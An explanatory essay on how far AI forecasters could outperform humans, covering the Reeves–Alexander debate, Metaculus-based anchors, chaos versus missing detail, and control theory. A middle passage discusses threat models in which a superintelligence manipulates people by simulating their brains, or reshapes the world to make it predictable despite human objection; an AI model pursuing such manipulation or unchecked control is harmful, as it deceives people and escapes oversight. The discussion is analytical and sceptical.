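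In a footnote, Reeves withdraws the part about superintelligence. He writes that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence" and that he means the next couple of years. His claim is therefore about near-future AI systems, and he leaves open how far ahead a superintelligent forecaster could predict.

Reeves also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why forecasting matters. They treat it as one of many tasks in which people are already near the limit, while he thinks it is an exception and that AI will far surpass people at most things. He compares failing to beat people at forecasting to failing to beat them at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had called forecasting a great test case in the post that started the exchange. He argued that if AI stops improving at about the level of the best people, Narayanan and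 Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. He expected a decisive answer within two years.

In his reply to Reeves, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will end up far better than the best human forecasters. He first disputes that the market's advantage in the 2010 study was small. Knowing which football teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as those basic facts did. Alexander calls these figures percentage points. They are actually points on the scoreboard, but the comparison holds either way.

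His point about films, that a 6% improvement on a logarithmic scale starts to sound "pretty good", is weaker. In dollars, the simple model is typically off by a factor of about 2.0 and the market by a factor of about 1.9, a difference that would hardly matter to a studio.

Alexander's main objection is that sport is a poor guide to world events, because leagues try to keep results uncertain so that people will watch. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the football markets' 0.04, which would not have been possible if the limit found in sport applied to geopolitics.

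This means the sports figure can't be applied directly to geopolitics, but it doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could do, since many geopolitical questions have fairly obvious answers. Alexander accepts a similar point about forecasting whether the United States will bomb a country. He expects that knowing whether the country is Iran or Canada matters more than using a market instead of another good method.

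Some important questions may be far more predictable than a football game. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who really understood AI and economics would know how far current methods can go and whether cheap AI labour would replace people or make their work more valuable. He suggests such a question might contain almost no irreducible uncertainty. That seems too strong, since the answer also depends on laws that nobody has written yet and perhaps on elections that a few hundred votes will decide. But on a distant question like this, understanding could matter more than precise measurement.

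Alexander also had an AI repeat the 2010 sports study with recent bets from Polymarket and Kalshi. The AI reported almost the same results, although far more people now bet and far more money is at stake. Alexander could not follow its reasoning and does not vouch for the result. If the result is correct, it supports Reeves's view on sport, because accuracy would have barely improved despite a huge increase in the reward for better forecasts.

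### Three anchors

Alexander estimates the ceiling using what he calls anchors. For each one, he takes a known improvement in forecasting or chess and asks how accurate AI would become if it improved on the best human forecasters by the same amount. He borrows the approach from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used similar rough comparisons to forecast progress in AI.

He gives the results on a scale based on Metaculus scores. Always saying 50% scores about −20, an average person 0, the combined forecast of the Metaculus crowd 25, and professional superforecasters 35. Samotsvety, a team he considers the best in the world, scores between 40 and 50 under good conditions. A perfect forecaster scores about 100.

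Alexander bases one estimate of the ceiling on the 2010 study. He assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as the markets improved on the simple models. He converts the study's errors into Brier scores, then into Metaculus scores, and gets a ceiling of 56.

Another estimate starts from Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters. Alexander says that people in 2010 would probably have guessed that a score of 35 was close to the maximum. Samotsvety then did better by combining unusually good forecasters with better tools. If AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beat the earlier superforecasters, it will reach 65 (apparently Samotsvety's 50 plus a gap of 15).

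Alexander's last anchor is chess. When a machine first beat the world champion in 1997, an extra pawn would have put the human player back ahead. Machines can now give up about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds to three because they may still be improving. Three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. For forecasting, he substitutes the gap between Samotsvety and the Metaculus professionals, triples it, and gets a ceiling of about 85.

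Alexander admits that his estimate has many weak steps and says that nobody can estimate the limit convincingly by this method. Several of his reference points are guesses or rough estimates, and he relied increasingly on AI for the calculations. The scale is logarithmic, so a point near the bottom represents more progress than a point near the top, which in theory hides what he wants to measure. He uses it anyway because most of the distortion is below zero. He also treats all geopolitical questions as alike, although he has just argued that they differ greatly.

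Most of the apparent room for improvement depends on Samotsvety's score of 50, which is disputed. Alexander acknowledges that the figure comes from the team's own account of its record, which he calls something of an advertisement, and that a reviewer told him 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. With 40, the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5. The Samotsvety anchor then gives 45 instead of 65, and adding three such gaps to Samotsvety's score gives 55 instead of 85. All three anchors would then lie between 45 and 56.

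A further problem with the chess anchor is that chess contains no chance, so every mistake in it is avoidable in principle. How far champions fall short of perfect play therefore does not show how much of a forecaster's error comes from poor reasoning and how much from events that nobody could foresee, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about. Some of Alexander's draft readers raised a different objection, that chess suits AI unusually well because a program can practise against itself millions of times. He answers that he is asking only how far the best people fall short of perfect play, regardless of how an AI might learn to do better, but this does not address the absence of chance in chess.

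All three anchors also assume, without any reason why it should stop there, that AI's total gain over people will be as large as some earlier gain. How much markets beat simple formulas by depended on what bettors happened to know in 2010. A much more capable forecaster could gain several times more than that, or less if the bettors had already found nearly everything. The anchors therefore show what the ceiling would be if certain analogies held, and can't be used as upper or lower bounds.

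### What 54% means

Metaculus scores are hard to interpret, so Alexander translates his results into probabilities. He imagines a prediction market that gives an event a 50% chance, with traders about as good as the professionals or Samotsvety, and assumes that the event will happen. On average, an AI with a score of 56 would have given the event a 54% chance, an AI with a score of 65 a 56% chance, and an AI with a score of 85 a 62% chance.

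A move from 50% to 54%, which Alexander worries might sound disappointing, is larger than it looks because it averages the cases in which the AI was right to disagree with the market and those in which it was wrong.

Suppose that a calibrated forecaster answers many questions on which the market says 50%. Its forecasts, p, average 0.5 and have a variance of v, which measures how widely they spread around that average. An event to which it gives probability p happens with probability p, so higher forecasts are more common among the events that happen. The average forecast for those events is the average of p² divided by the average of p:

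(0.25 + v) / 0.5 = 0.5 + 2v

The forecaster's expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is

0.25 − v

An average of 54% on events that happen therefore means v is 0.02. The square root of 0.02 is about 0.14, so the forecaster typically differs from a market price of 50% by about 14 points, giving a forecast of 36% or 64%. If it uses those two forecasts equally often, 64% of the events that happen will be ones it gave a 64% chance, and 36% will be ones it gave a 36% chance. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%.

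| Anchor | Average forecast if the event happens | v | Typical forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 54% | 0.02 | 36% or 64% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety over other superforecasters | 56% | 0.03 | 33% or 67% | 0.22 |
| Chess machines over champions | 62% | 0.06 | 26% or 74% | 0.19 |

If a contract costs 50 cents and a trader knows it has a 64% chance of paying a dollar, the trader can expect to make 14 cents, a return of 28%. Alexander says he visits prediction markets to learn whether something he cares about is more like 55% or 75% likely. Even his lowest anchor implies that an AI would often move such a probability by 14 percentage points.

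The same table also shows that these anchors support only limited optimism. The market's Brier score on evenly balanced questions is 0.25, and the three anchors imply reductions of 8%, 12% and 24%. Even on the chess anchor, the best possible forecaster would still have about three quarters of the market's error. Reeves expects AI to be slightly better than people, and an 8% reduction might well count as slight. The two men disagree less on these questions than their rhetoric suggests.

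Alexander's lowest estimate, 54%, depends on the 2010 study, in which the markets' advantage over the simple models was 3 to 6%. Reducing the root mean squared error by 4% reduces the Brier score by about 8%, from 0.25 to 0.23, which is what an average of 54% implies. The estimate is therefore the study's result in different units, applied to world events on the assumption that it carries over.

Alexander's translation is also hard to reconcile with his scale. A perfect forecaster would give a 100% chance to every event that happens. The average forecast rises by only six percentage points between scores of 65 and 85, but it would have to rise by 38 between 85 and 100. If a point near the top represents less progress than one near the bottom, as he says, the last 15 points should not make such a large difference. The mismatch probably comes from rough arithmetic somewhere in the chain, which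 makes the 62% more doubtful than it looks in the table.

### From accuracy to distance

None of these figures measures how far ahead anyone could predict. A Brier score of 0.23 could describe forecasts of next week's events or of events in 2050. The 2010 study covered forecasts made days ahead, and the Metaculus contests mostly cover a few months, so reference points based on them apply at most to those time spans. Converting a ceiling on accuracy into a prediction horizon also requires knowing how quickly skill declines with time.

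A simple formula can illustrate the difference. Suppose that a forecaster's skill starts at S₀ for events in the very near future and fades exponentially with the distance t:

skill = S₀ e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time in which skill falls to about 37% of its earlier value. On this curve skill never quite reaches zero, so the horizon has to be the point where it falls to some minimum useful level, m. Solving for the time gives

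horizon = τ ln(S₀/m)

The numbers in the next table are invented, with the minimum useful skill set at 0.05.

| Forecaster | S₀ | τ | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| Twice the initial skill | 0.8 | 1 year | 2.8 years |
| Perfect initial skill | 1.0 | 1 year | 3.0 years |
| Skill that fades a third as fast | 0.4 | 3 years | 6.2 years |

Doubling the initial skill, S₀, adds only about eight months to the horizon, and even perfect foresight of the very near future adds less than a year. Making skill fade a third as fast triples the horizon. The horizon formula for chaotic systems has the same form. Alexander's anchors are estimates of something like S₀, so even if one of them were exactly right, a superintelligent forecaster's horizon could still be two years or twenty, depending on how slowly skill fades (τ).

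Existing comparisons of good and ordinary forecasters do not separate initial skill from the rate at which it fades. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The superforecasters could have gained those 240 days with about 1.9 times the initial skill, if τ is one year for both groups, or with equal initial skill that fades one-fifth as fast.

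If skill is measured at two distances, τ equals the difference in distance divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two skills. In Tetlock's long-range study, the nuclear specialists' skill fell from about 67% at 10 years to 50% at 25, which gives a τ of roughly 50 years. On border changes, skill fell from about 36% to 12%, which gives about 14 years. These estimates are very rough because they depend on a handful of events and the 25-year questions also covered the first ten years. The nuclear specialists' skill at five years was also about zero, which no such curve can fit. But the large gap between the two results suggests that τ depends heavily on the subject, so a single ceiling for "geopolitics" could correspond to many different horizons.

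AI forecasters make τ easier to measure. According to Hindustan Times, companies give their AI systems snapshots of past data and rerun them on questions whose answers are known. Unlike a person, an AI could forecast the same event from what was known a month, six months and two years beforehand, with no memory of its other attempts. Because the event would be the same each time, a fall in accuracy could not come from people asking different questions about the distant future. Such a test would measure both S₀ and τ for that AI, but only for events after its training data ends, which for now limits it to distances of months or at most a few years.

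## Chaos or missing detail: the dispute over what remains unpredicted

Measuring how fast accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead does not show why it falls. For example, nobody can predict the day of California's next large earthquake, and AI Impacts considers whether chaos is the reason. Earthquakes ultimately come from the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle. That motion may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years, which is far too long for the chaos to prevent a forecast for next year. AI Impacts suggests instead that earthquakes are hard to predict because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure and because rocks break far faster than the mantle moves.

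A forecaster with sensors all along a fault might predict an earthquake well, or it might find that the timing depends on cracks too small for any instrument to detect. On the chaos-dominated view, most forecasting failures have causes like those cracks, whereas on the detail-heavy view, better sensors would prevent most failures.

### The case for low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson question the common assumption that a superintelligence could do much better than people at nearly everything. It couldn't at noughts and crosses, because almost anyone can learn to force a draw. They are interested instead in tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly, which they describe as having a low ceiling. They chose to study prediction because a superintelligence should have an unusually large advantage there, larger than in tasks that need nimble hands, so a limit on prediction would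 be more surprising.

Their standard example of a low ceiling is the path of a pinball, which becomes unpredictable after about a dozen bounces. They infer that intelligence is much less useful when a plan depends on predicting chaotic motion. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

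AI Impacts describes one kind of manipulation that chaos in the brain would prevent. A superintelligence might simulate someone's brain, try many messages on the simulation, and send the real person whichever worked best. This method fails if the simulation stops matching the brain within about a second. AI Impacts also dismisses stories in which an AI causes human extinction by saying something to its operator that slightly changes his tone of voice in his next conversation, which sets off a long chain of events. It argues that at least one link in such a chain would be chaotic, so nobody could plan it in advance.

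The argument is convincing against the long chain of events but much weaker against manipulation in general. A fraudster doesn't need to know what each of the victim's brain cells will do. He can use a story that works on many people, watch how this victim reacts, and adjust. AI Impacts suggests checking how well the most effective human brainwashing works, but had not yet done so. It thinks the limit on persuasion may be fairly low, and that simulating the victim is probably not the way to reach it.

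In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman went further, arguing that intelligence matters more for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term goals, where people must rely on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. On their view, people helped by specialised AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligence in running a company or a country.

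AI Impacts disagrees, arguing that good rules of thumb are hard to find, so a long-term task may demand just as much intelligence even if each further increase helps less. The Swedish data would also fit if the people who choose chief executives accept somewhat lower cognitive ability in return for charisma. AI Impacts adds that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. So even AI Impacts, which has made the most detailed case from chaos, does not claim that chaos accounts for most human failures.

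Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an otherwise very optimistic essay. He lists chaos among the things that could hold back an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners. He writes that even incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under gravity, "only marginally further ahead" than people and computers can today.

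His claim is about chaotic systems "in the general case", and he does not estimate how much of the world is chaotic. He suspects that the economy behaves a bit like a chaotic system, which would make it hard to manage from the centre. But he also reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson replied that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to gather enough data to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. If Brynjolfsson is right, parts of the economy look chaotic only because nobody had yet collected the relevant information in one place.

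Amodei lists missing data as a separate obstacle. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few experimental results to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help much without a bigger accelerator. Their uncertainty is reducible, but only with new data. He expects intelligence to find ways around many such obstacles over time, partly by designing the instruments that supply the data. A superintelligent forecaster may therefore be able to predict much further ahead after twenty years of building instruments than in its first year.

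### Details that look like noise

The detail-heavy view draws on the experience of people who looked closely at something and found more there than they expected. It has no equivalent of the pinball calculation. *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (Salvatier, 2017) begins with building a staircase. The job seems simple, but timber warps as it dries, so a straight line drawn on a board may not lead where the builder calculated it would. Screws go in slightly crooked and pull the brackets out of line. Each stage of the work contains smaller tasks, and mistakes in those can ruin the stairs.

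The same is true in physics. Water boils at a higher temperature in a glass pot than in a metal one, and higher still if someone first cleans the glass with acid. A drop of water trapped between two other liquids can reach 300 °C without boiling, though the standard boiling point is 100 °C. Someone who measured boiling points without knowing this would get scattered results and might well attribute the scatter to chance.

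Salvatier writes that when people miss an important detail, "things can just seem messy and noisy instead". Mistaking missing detail for noise matters most for forecasting. Early thermometers often contained brandy or other spirits, and some people proposed alcohol as the standard liquid. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss physicist Jean-André De Luc showed by careful work that alcohol expands unevenly as it warms, in a way that depends on its strength. Some of the disagreement between thermometers had looked random but had a cause that could be found.

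People can also overlook a use for something they already know. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Researchers had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general, a delay that measurement limits don't fully explain.

Chaos can also help a forecaster. *Out of Control*, a book by the journalist Kevin Kelly, reports that the physicist Doyne Farmer likens chaos to a record with two sides. The popular side is that order can dissolve into unpredictability, and the neglected side is that something that looks random may follow a simple rule, and anyone who finds the rule can predict it for a short time. A statistician who saw only a list of the positions in Guinn's one-line example might take them for noise, but someone who worked out the rule could predict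 the next few dozen.

But Salvatier's observation also supports the opposite conclusion, that the world is too intricate to simulate. Knowing how timber warps doesn't help anyone boil water. If every trade, office and family has its own details, a forecaster of a whole country would have to learn an immense number of them, and many would change before it finished learning them.

Whether that is hopeless depends on how unequal the details are. Suppose that 1,000 independent details determine an outcome and that a forecaster can find the 100 most important. If all of them matter equally, the forecaster can account for 10% of the variation. If the second most important detail matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the same 100 details account for 69%. The Fragile Families interviews, which produced no short list of missing facts, suggest that the details are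 closer to equally important, at least for teenagers' school grades.

Rao, in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?*, replies to Salvatier with a video whose images look endlessly intricate. A program short enough to fit in a tweet generates the whole video, although it also uses some existing code. An observer may therefore greatly overestimate how much there is to learn. But a short program does not guarantee predictability, because Guinn's rule is even shorter and still produces behaviour that cannot be forecast far ahead. Neither a simple description nor a wealth of detail determines whether a system can be predicted.

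### Whether the argument proves too much

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that the simplest form of the argument from chaos must be wrong somewhere. That argument says that achieving goals requires prediction, that chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, and that a superintelligence is therefore impossible. Nothing in this reasoning is specific to machines, so if it were sound, it would also show that people could not have built cities or reached the Moon.

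This refutes the simplest form of the argument, which Heninger and Johnson don't defend. They claim that there are low limits on how well particular things can be predicted, which can be consistent with what people have achieved. The limit of about fifteen days on weather forecasts, for example, is compatible with all of forecasters' past success, but it implies that a superintelligence could not forecast the weather on a particular day a month from now. The objection therefore works against general pessimism about intelligence, but not against a limit that somebody has measured for a particular system.

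Defenders of the general conclusion would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world and that only chaos is left. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that nobody has shown this. Any proof would have to allow for the progress that people expect to make in the coming decades and rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system. Without such a proof, it argues, there is no reason to be confident that little remains to be found.

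It is equally hard to be confident that a lot remains to be predicted. The records suggest the amount varies with the subject and the data. In football, betting markets with large rewards for accuracy barely beat a formula based on wins and losses, so public information about a game seems to offer little further improvement. In biology, Amodei thinks major discoveries could come ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck.

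Discovering new regularities also does not always let us predict further ahead. Gene editing gives doctors more control over cells, but it has probably made the state of medicine in 2060 harder to foresee, because it created possibilities that nobody had considered. Popper's argument that we cannot predict the growth of knowledge applies here.

### A problem that gave way

Protein folding shows how badly people can misjudge whether a problem is hopeless. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it works only after it has folded into the right shape. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could take a vast number of shapes. If each of 100 links can sit in three positions, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A computer that tried ten trillion of them a second would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all.

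Since 1994, research teams have competed every two years to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The contest scores predictions from 0 to 100. In its hardest category, the best teams typically scored around 40 or below for about a decade up to 2016. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, scored nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020. Its creators won a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

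AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over the decades, rather than searching through the possible shapes. It also learned from the amino acid sequences of related proteins in many species, which biologists had been collecting for years. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a change in the other, because otherwise the protein would stop working. Pairs that change together across species are therefore probably close together in the folded shape.

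A forecaster in 2016 would have been wrong to conclude from either the flat scores or the enormous number of possible shapes that predictions could not get much better. The number of possibilities is a poor measure of difficulty when a method can ignore nearly all of them. The improvement required both data and a better method.

But folding is an unusually favourable case. Many proteins reach much the same shape from almost any starting position, so small differences at the start disappear as the chain folds, whereas in a chaotic system they grow. AlphaFold predicts the final shape, not the path each atom takes to reach it, which is as unpredictable as ever. Biologists can also measure the same protein repeatedly, while a revolution happens only once. AlphaFold's success is therefore good evidence that an intricate problem may be solvable, but almost no evidence that a chaotic one is.

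### Steering what one cannot predict

Critics of the pinball argument object that it describes a player who does nothing. Skilled players mostly keep the ball away from the disks and can make a game last for hours. The critics argue that intelligence is mainly the ability to bring about results, and that an agent that can keep making corrections has little need for long forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* quotes the remark "What we cannot predict, we shall control," which it attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann.

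Control has a price, and engineers can calculate it. The data-rate theorem, which several groups of control theorists proved around the year 2000, gives the least information that a controller must receive to keep an unstable system within bounds. On Heninger's pinball table, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by at least five. One bit of fresh measurement can show which half of the uncertain range contains the ball, so R bits can divide the uncertainty by 2ᴿ. To stop it growing from one bounce to the next, the player needs

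5 / 2ᴿ ≤ 1, or R ≥ log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per bounce

The table assumes that the player starts with an uncertainty of 1 mm and loses control when it reaches 2 cm.

| Fresh measurement per bounce | Change in uncertainty per bounce | Bounces before losing control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 2 |
| 1 bit | 2.5 times | 4 |
| 2 bits | 1.25 times | 14 |
| 3 bits | 0.625 times | no limit |

The amount of information the player gets can vary from bounce to bounce. Three bounces multiply the uncertainty by 125, and getting two bits, then two, then three divides it by 128, so the player just keeps up.

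A forecaster who wants to predict 1,000 bounces in advance needs about 2,300 bits of precision at the start, which no instrument could supply. A player who wants to control the ball for 1,000 bounces needs the same number of bits in total, but can collect them a few at a time with an ordinary camera while the ball is moving.

The player also has to act in time. If the camera locates the ball to within 0.01 mm and the player's pushes can correct an error of at most 1 mm, a push can still fix the error after two bounces, when it is 0.25 mm, but not after three, when it is 1.25 mm. In a system with many independent ways of going wrong, the controller needs enough bits for all of them together, and weather has an enormous number of them. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but that they would have to adjust their efforts daily to keep it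 on course.

An agent can avoid this problem if it can change the system so that errors shrink. A double pendulum, which is two rods joined end to end, normally swings chaotically, but *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that shaking it rapidly enough makes it stand upright. Nobody has to measure anything, because the shaking pushes the rods back whenever they lean. A pinball player does something similar by letting the ball settle against a raised flipper, after which its earlier path no longer matters.

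AI Impacts expects any intelligent planner to prefer arrangements like these, because a less chaotic world is easier to plan for. Engineers, for example, try to keep fluids flowing smoothly, and city planners do the same with traffic. AI Impacts connects this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. A superintelligence with enough power might therefore be able to predict further ahead by simplifying the world around it. But other people would also be shaping the world, and could undo its work if they noticed and objected.

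Being able to steer a system does not extend how far ahead a forecaster can predict it by watching alone. The player with the camera could not predict the ball's thousandth bounce in advance without steering the ball. So the steering objection refutes the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence weak, but not the claim that chaos limits its foresight.

But events can be easier to predict when others steer them. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online material for a book about the dangers of AI, gives the example of playing against the chess program Stockfish. A weaker player can't predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win. Stockfish will find a good reply to whatever its opponent does, so nearly all possible games end the same way.

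This kind of forecast requires knowing what the stronger side wants. The rules of chess define each player's aim, but outsiders might misjudge the aims of a government or an AI. The stronger side's advantage must also be large enough. If Stockfish started without its queen against a world champion, its skill might not be enough to win, and an observer would have no reason to favour either of two equally strong programs. When a powerful agent with known aims faces weak resistance, a forecaster may be able to predict the result years ahead without being able to predict any of the steps leading to it.

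### Observations that would separate the views

One way to estimate how much forecasting error comes from missing detail is to track the error as data and models improve. Suppose three successive tenfold increases in data reduce the error from 0.200 to 0.160, then 0.140, then 0.130. Each gain is half the one before, so the error appears to be approaching 0.120, and the rest may seem irreducible. If the error instead kept falling by similar amounts, that would favour the missing-detail view.

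But a curve can also level off because people keep using the same kinds of data or methods. The protein contest looked stuck for a decade. In the Dutch births contest, extra register data had almost stopped helping, yet a survey of people's plans did better. Levelling off is much stronger evidence when it persists after someone adds a new kind of data, or when a known mechanism explains it, as storm clouds do in weather forecasting.

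Researchers could also check whether strong forecasters who work independently arrive at the same probabilities. If only chance remains, they should. When they differ, simple arithmetic shows that some of their error was avoidable. For any event, the Brier score of the average of two forecasts is

average of the two scores − (gap between the forecasts)² / 4

If one forecaster says 70% and another says 50%, a forecast of 60% beats their average score by 0.01, whether or not the event happens. Large disagreements therefore prove that better forecasts were possible.

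Agreement among forecasters proves much less, because they may all lack the same fact. The Fragile Families teams probably did, since they worked from one survey. AI forecasters may be even less independent, because companies train them on much of the same text. A better test would be to give each forecaster different sources and check whether they still agree.

The remaining approach is to examine forecasts that failed. If investigators usually find a fact that was available beforehand and should have changed the forecast, that supports the view that errors come mainly from missing detail, whereas usually finding an accident, such as fog over Munich, supports the view that they come mainly from chaos.

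Hindsight makes this evidence unreliable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred judged it more likely, on the evidence in the account, than people who were told no outcome. Salvatier describes a similar effect, in which a detail people had missed soon seems too obvious to mention once they notice it. An investigator may therefore call a miss avoidable when nobody could have picked out the decisive fact in time. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a miss that looks like bad luck may have had a cause nobody has noticed yet.

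Researchers can guard against hindsight by hiding the outcomes. They could collect records from before several crises, add records from similar situations that did not become crises, and ask investigators to identify which records preceded a crisis. If the investigators succeeded, the forecasters had missed something they could have known. If they failed, the cause might be chance or information missing from the records, such as a conversation nobody wrote down.
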